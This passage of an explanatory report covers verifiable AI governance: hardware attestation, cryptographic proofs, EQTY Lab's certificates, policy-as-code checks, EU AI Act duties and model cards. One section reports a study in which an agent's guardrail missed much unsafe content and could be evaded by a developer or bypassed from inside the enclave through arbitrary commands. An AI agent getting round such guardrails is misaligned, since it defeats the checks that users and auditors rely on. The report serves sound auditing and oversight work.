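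EQTY Lab made its claim 16 months before FlashProve came out, when proofs were slower. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, puts the best proofs for language models at "thousands of times slower" than ordinary use, still well short of EQTY Lab's figure of 440,000. EQTY Lab may have used an older proof system, or compared a proof made on an ordinary processor with an attested run on a Blackwell GPU.

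noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* discusses one proof system that reportedly handles 53 tokens per second on an H100 and another that needs 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. The first is nearly 8,000 times as fast, but noze points out that the models and hardware differ, so the ratio doesn't measure progress.

For most customers, attestation is still the more practical choice, even if its advantage is closer to 80-fold than 400,000-fold. Attestation can also cover training, whereas FlashProve proves only a model's replies. Proofs make more sense when the customer doesn't want to depend on a chip maker.

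### What an auditor has to trust

An auditor who accepts an attestation trusts the company that made the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that confidential computing requires trust in the hardware's designer, its manufacturer and how they manage their keys. Someone who stole a chip maker's signing keys might be able to produce a convincing attestation for a computation that never ran in a TEE.

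The auditor also has to keep up with firmware. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company issues new signed components when its protections need repair, and everyone involved has to install them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the list of approved measurements must also be recent. With an old list, the auditor might accept software with a known flaw.

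Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports on 2025 research showing that people with physical access to a server can defeat the TEE protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such attacks outside the scope of its protections. According to noze, the stated protections of NVIDIA's H100 also exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

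It therefore matters who has custody of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes proof of which software is running from proof that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and warns that people often confuse the two. If the hospital's contractor trained the model on a server in its own office, the contractor would have both the strongest motive to cheat and access to the hardware. Renting a server from a company like SCAN would be safer, as long as the contractor couldn't enter the data centre and SCAN had no reason to help it cheat.

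Model size is another limit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A hospital's diagnostic model would be far smaller, but a frontier developer couldn't count on using Verifiable Compute for its largest systems.

### Attested code can still be unsafe

Jin and colleagues tested what attestation can show about AI agents. They put an agent inside a TEE together with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs for problems. Their system then gave users proof that the guardrail had run before each reply.

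The researchers tested the proof by tampering with the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable, catching only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of conversations that included toxic messages. A user could therefore receive a harmful reply with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

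They also point out that the agent might bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE if the surrounding program lets it run arbitrary commands. The attestation would still look normal, because the program already contained this weakness when the hardware measured it at load time.

Another gap appears when the agent uses outside models, because the TEE doesn't extend to the computers running them. The attested code can show only which service the agent contacted. If a bank ran its loan agent under Verifiable Compute and the agent sent each application to an outside model, an auditor could confirm that the agent sent the request. To learn which model answered, the auditor would need an attestation or a proof from the company running the model.

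## Using certificates in an audit, and how they differ from model cards

An auditor usually starts with written rules, such as a law or a bank's own policy, and looks for evidence that a developer followed them. EQTY Lab's Governance Studio automates part of this work. Compliance officers can start from templates or write their own rules, an approach NSFOCUS calls "Policy as Code".

### From a written rule to a machine check

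Most written rules are too vague for a computer to check. The clearest public example of making them precise is the *AIGF Certification Pipeline*, a project from FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance. It turns FINOS's AI guidance for financial firms, which recommends 23 measures against AI risks, into automatic checks. The project splits each measure into smaller controls with a yes-or-no answer, or close to one, and sets out who is responsible for each control, whether it is mandatory and what evidence would satisfy it.

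One of these controls covers the encryption of stored data. Its text requires system owners to establish clear policies, which no program can test. The project therefore adds exact values that a program can compare with a system's settings: a list of approved encryption methods, a minimum key length of 256 bits and new keys every 90 days.

Even this short example contains a mistake. The approved methods include AES-192 and AES-128-GCM, which use 192-bit and 128-bit keys, so a system using either one would pass the first test and fail the second. A person has to notice the conflict and decide which line is right.

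FINOS estimates that about half of the controls concern a system's design, such as keeping sensitive data separate. Another quarter apply to each request while the system runs. For these, FINOS uses *Cupcake*, an open-source program from EQTY Lab that intercepts an agent's actions and can block them, change them or tell the agent what to correct. A bank could use it to block any refund above €500 that no employee has approved. The last quarter are procedures such as regular audits, which FINOS assigns to EQTY Lab's tools.

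FINOS acknowledges that its open-source tools can test whether a rule works but can't prove that the rule was in force every time the system ran. It suggests that Governance Studio, a commercial product, could provide this proof, but it reports no test of the combined pipeline.

### What happens when a check fails

Developers can use EQTY Lab's Python kit to register their records with a Governance Studio project, according to EQTY Lab's *Examples*. A governance gate halts the system if it fails a mandatory rule, and can also notify staff or open a repair task in another tool. In its 2024 release, EQTY Lab listed connectors for ServiceNow, which companies use to assign and track work, and for the data platforms Databricks and Palantir.

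Suppose a bank requires a bias test for every credit model. If a team tried to release a model without one, the gate would stop the release and could create a ServiceNow task for the team. The team would run the test, register the result and try again.

If the system passes, the software can issue a certificate. The customer chooses the rules, so a company with one easy rule could get a certificate as readily as a company with fifty strict ones. An auditor should therefore read the rules before the result, and ask whether a manager can override the gate and whether the certificate would record the override. EQTY Lab covers neither point in the release.

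Halting a system isn't always the safest response. If a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, stopping it suddenly during a night shift could do more harm than an overdue document. The hospital would do better to run most checks before release and have a manual procedure ready for the rest.

### A rule about licensed data

An automated check that "all training data is licensed" can pass even when some of the data is not. Suppose a company trains a music model on 10,000 recordings, and its rule passes if the licence field of every dataset contains a licence from an approved list. An employee copies the entry from last year's dataset, although 2,000 of the new recordings came from a website that had no right to share them. Because the field contains an approved licence, the model passes the check, and the certificate lists the rule as passed, with every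 hash and signature correct.

A better rule would require the record label to sign a statement naming the CID of the exact collection. The employee could no longer pass the check by typing a few words, and adding a recording would change the CID. But the label might have licensed recordings it didn't own, and no program could discover that from the record, so the auditor would have to read the contracts.

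A weaker rule that only required some text in the licence field would be close to useless, because ClimateGPT's benchmark record would pass it with an entry that refers readers to an unnamed "official site".

### AI Guardian and the October 2025 launch

AI agents need checks while they work because a developer can't predict everything they will do, and EQTY Lab offers AI Guardian for this purpose. The Cryptonomist's *AI and blockchain* (June 2025) described a plan by EQTY Lab, Accenture and the Hedera Foundation to use AI Guardian in government. The foundation funds projects on Hedera's network, so it has an interest in the plan's success.

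The launch followed in October. Jengar (2025) reported it on the 30th in *EQTY Lab Integrates AI Governance Solution on Hedera Blockchain*, which calls the product "Verifiable Governance and Sovereignty". The product combines AI Guardian's policies for agents with records on Hedera's ledger, and it runs on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's service for renting AI computers. It is for government, public safety and critical infrastructure, according to crypto.news' *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera*.

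"Sovereignty" here means control by a country or region. A ministry might, for example, forbid its agents to send citizens' records to servers abroad. Since attestations usually don't include a location, the ministry might have to trust the cloud provider about where the servers are.

The launch is weak evidence that governments use the product. The crypto.news report relies on a press release, and Hedera said in an undated post that Accenture was still developing its version.

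In March 2026, EQTY Lab announced two kinds of check for agents under Verifiable Runtime. One applies fixed rules, which always produce the same result for the same action. The other uses guardrail models, which estimate whether an action is safe and can be wrong. An auditor needs to know which kind an agent passed, given how much unsafe content Jin and colleagues' guardrail missed.

The company also promised "delegation chains", which record who authorised each action. If an agent paid a false invoice, an investigator could use the chain to find the employee whose authority the agent had used. The investigator would still have to judge whether the employee should have given an agent that authority.

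### What the EU AI Act requires

Hedera claims that organisations can use EQTY Lab's records to prove they comply with rules such as the EU AI Act. NSFOCUS suggests that a company can code the Act's transparency requirements into a policy so that all its AI operations comply automatically. But those requirements include clear and complete instructions for the people who use a system, and although a program can check that the instructions exist, someone has to read them to know whether they are clear.

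The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems and put them on the market. Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

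- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The National Law Review puts credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. The duties would therefore apply to a bank's credit model eight months before they apply to a hospital's diagnostic model.

#### Technical documentation

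Article 11 requires a provider to write technical documentation before selling a system, and to keep the documentation up to date. A certificate could supply some of the contents listed in Annex IV, such as the software versions, the origin of the training data and the steps in development. Annex IV also requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". EQTY Lab's signatures could help meet this requirement, provided the signing key belongs to a responsible person and not to a server that a whole department uses.

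People would still have to write much of the rest. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's purpose, explain the main design choices, assess human oversight and report the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The 2026 amendment simplifies the paperwork for smaller companies, but they would still need someone who understands the system to write it.

#### Automatic logs

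Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its use. A developer could use EQTY Lab's kit to log every diagnosis with the model version that produced it, and anchor the logs on Hedera's ledger.

The provider's harder task is choosing which events to record. A hospital might have an accurate log of 10,000 diagnoses that leaves out the 800 cases in which doctors overruled the model, though those cases would be the best warning of a problem. Even if the log included them, someone would have to read it and decide whether 800 is too many.

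#### Keeping the records

Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market (Article 18) and the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19). A hash on Hedera's ledger would help show that a ten-year-old document is unchanged, but only if the provider still has the file.

The provider should also keep a copy of the software that checks the records, because the format may change, as it has since ClimateGPT.

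#### Conformity assessment

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43 lets providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, including credit models. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For AI in medical devices, the assessment is part of the one that device law already requires, which usually involves a notified body for diagnostic software.

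A certificate could save the notified body time by showing which model the provider tested and on which data. The body would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough. Under Annex VII, a body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own.

A provider also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. An auditor could tell from a new CID that the model had changed, but not whether the change was a full retraining or a trivial edit, so an expert has to decide whether the modification is substantial.

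#### Two kinds of certificate

The EU AI Act has its own certificates, which can easily be confused with EQTY Lab's. Under Article 44, notified bodies issue them after assessing a system. They last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for stand-alone systems, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them if the system stops meeting the requirements.

EQTY Lab's software issues certificates automatically, based on rules the customer has chosen. The company doesn't present itself as a notified body. A provider that needs an Article 44 certificate could offer EQTY Lab's as supporting evidence, but not as a replacement.

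No regulator or notified body appears to have publicly accepted an EQTY Lab certificate as evidence, and no independent audit of such a certificate appears to be public. This is unsurprising for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties will not apply for at least another year. The closest report of official use is NSFOCUS's unconfirmed account involving European prosecutors.

### Model cards and certificates

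Dataset documentation is the equivalent of a model card for data. It describes who collected the data, how they collected it, and which people or situations are missing. A certificate, by contrast, mostly covers which files and computations went into the model.

| Question | Model card or dataset documentation | EQTY Lab certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | The developer's account of suitable and unsuitable uses | At most, a description that someone typed in |
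| What are its known limits? | Weaknesses and untested groups, if the developer discloses them | Whether a required test is missing |
| How did it do in tests? | Scores and an explanation of what they mean | Which test ran, on which model and data, with a link to the results |
| Which exact data did it use? | Usually a name and a description | The data's CID |
| Who signed? | Often a named team, without a signature | The signer's DID, which the auditor must match to a person or organisation |
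| Has anything changed? | A version number or edit history, if the developer keeps one | A different CID after any change to the file, however small |

#### The hospital's two questions

Suppose a hospital buys a model that detects pneumonia in chest scans. The developer trained it on an archive of 40,000 scans from patients who had agreed to share them. The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the developer used the approved archive, and whether the model works for all groups of patients.

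On the first question, the model card gives the auditor only the developer's word. With the certificate, the auditor can make three comparisons:

1. The CID of the training data should match the CID that the hospital's data manager signed when approving the archive.
2. The CID of the finished model should match the files that the hospital has installed.
3. The hardware's attestation should match the approved training program.

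If all three match, the auditor has good evidence that the developer trained this model on this archive. The auditor should still read the training program to look for undeclared inputs, and check the consent forms to confirm that the patients agreed.

For the second question, the certificate might even mislead. Suppose the developer tested the model on 2,000 scans and it was right on 92.3% of them. The hospital's rule requires 90%, so the model passes. But the model was right on 94% of the 1,900 scans from adults and only 60% of the 100 scans from children. Children's scans made up only 5% of the test, so they hardly affected the overall result.

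A good model card would give the results for each group and warn against using the model for children. The auditor could then ask the hospital to restrict the model to adults, or ask the developer for a larger test, because with only 100 children the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Doctors would have to decide what accuracy is acceptable, which depends on what happens to a child whose pneumonia the model misses.

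If the hospital had written a better rule that required 90% accuracy in every age group, the gate would have stopped the model. But someone has to know which groups matter to write such a rule, and they would probably learn that from doctors, earlier studies or a model card.

#### Using both together

The developer can also register the model card as a file in the same record as the model. The auditor could then check that the card belongs to the installed version. If the developer later removed the warning about children, the card's CID would change, and the auditor could show that the card included the warning when the hospital bought the model.

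The developer could still have invented the figure for children. The auditor could catch this by using the certificate to find the original test results and recalculating the accuracy for each group. The best reason to have both documents is that the card contains claims that matter to patients, and the auditor can use the certificate to find the files needed to check some of them.

### Other tools for the same problem

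A hospital that only wants to know that nobody altered a model on its way from the developer may not need the whole suite. Model signing from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, would be enough. It binds the hashes of the model's files to the signer's identity or key. The method is free and fairly simple, but the signature alone doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

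Machine-readable component lists, sometimes called AI bills of materials, record the names and versions of a system's models, datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. If researchers found a hidden flaw in a public dataset, a hospital could search its lists for every system that used that dataset. However, the supplier writes the list and can leave things out. A signature would show who made the list, but not whether it is complete.

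Mithril Security's *AICert* is closer to Verifiable Compute. It binds the hash of a model to the hash of the code and data that produced it. Developers provide their training program and dataset, run the training on a machine with suitable security hardware and receive a certificate to share with users. Mithril Security argues for using hardware because training involves some randomness, so an auditor who repeated it would get a slightly different model and couldn't verify the original by comparing hashes.

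AICert is open source, which makes it easier for outsiders to inspect, but Mithril Security describes it as still in development. Unlike EQTY Lab's suite, it doesn't cover customers' own rules or the supervision of agents. Both companies have called their certificates the first of their kind.

Mithril Security also claims that AICert can prove the absence of biased or copyrighted data. That goes too far for the same reason as with the music model. The hardware can confirm which files the developer used, but someone else has to find out what is in them and who owns them.
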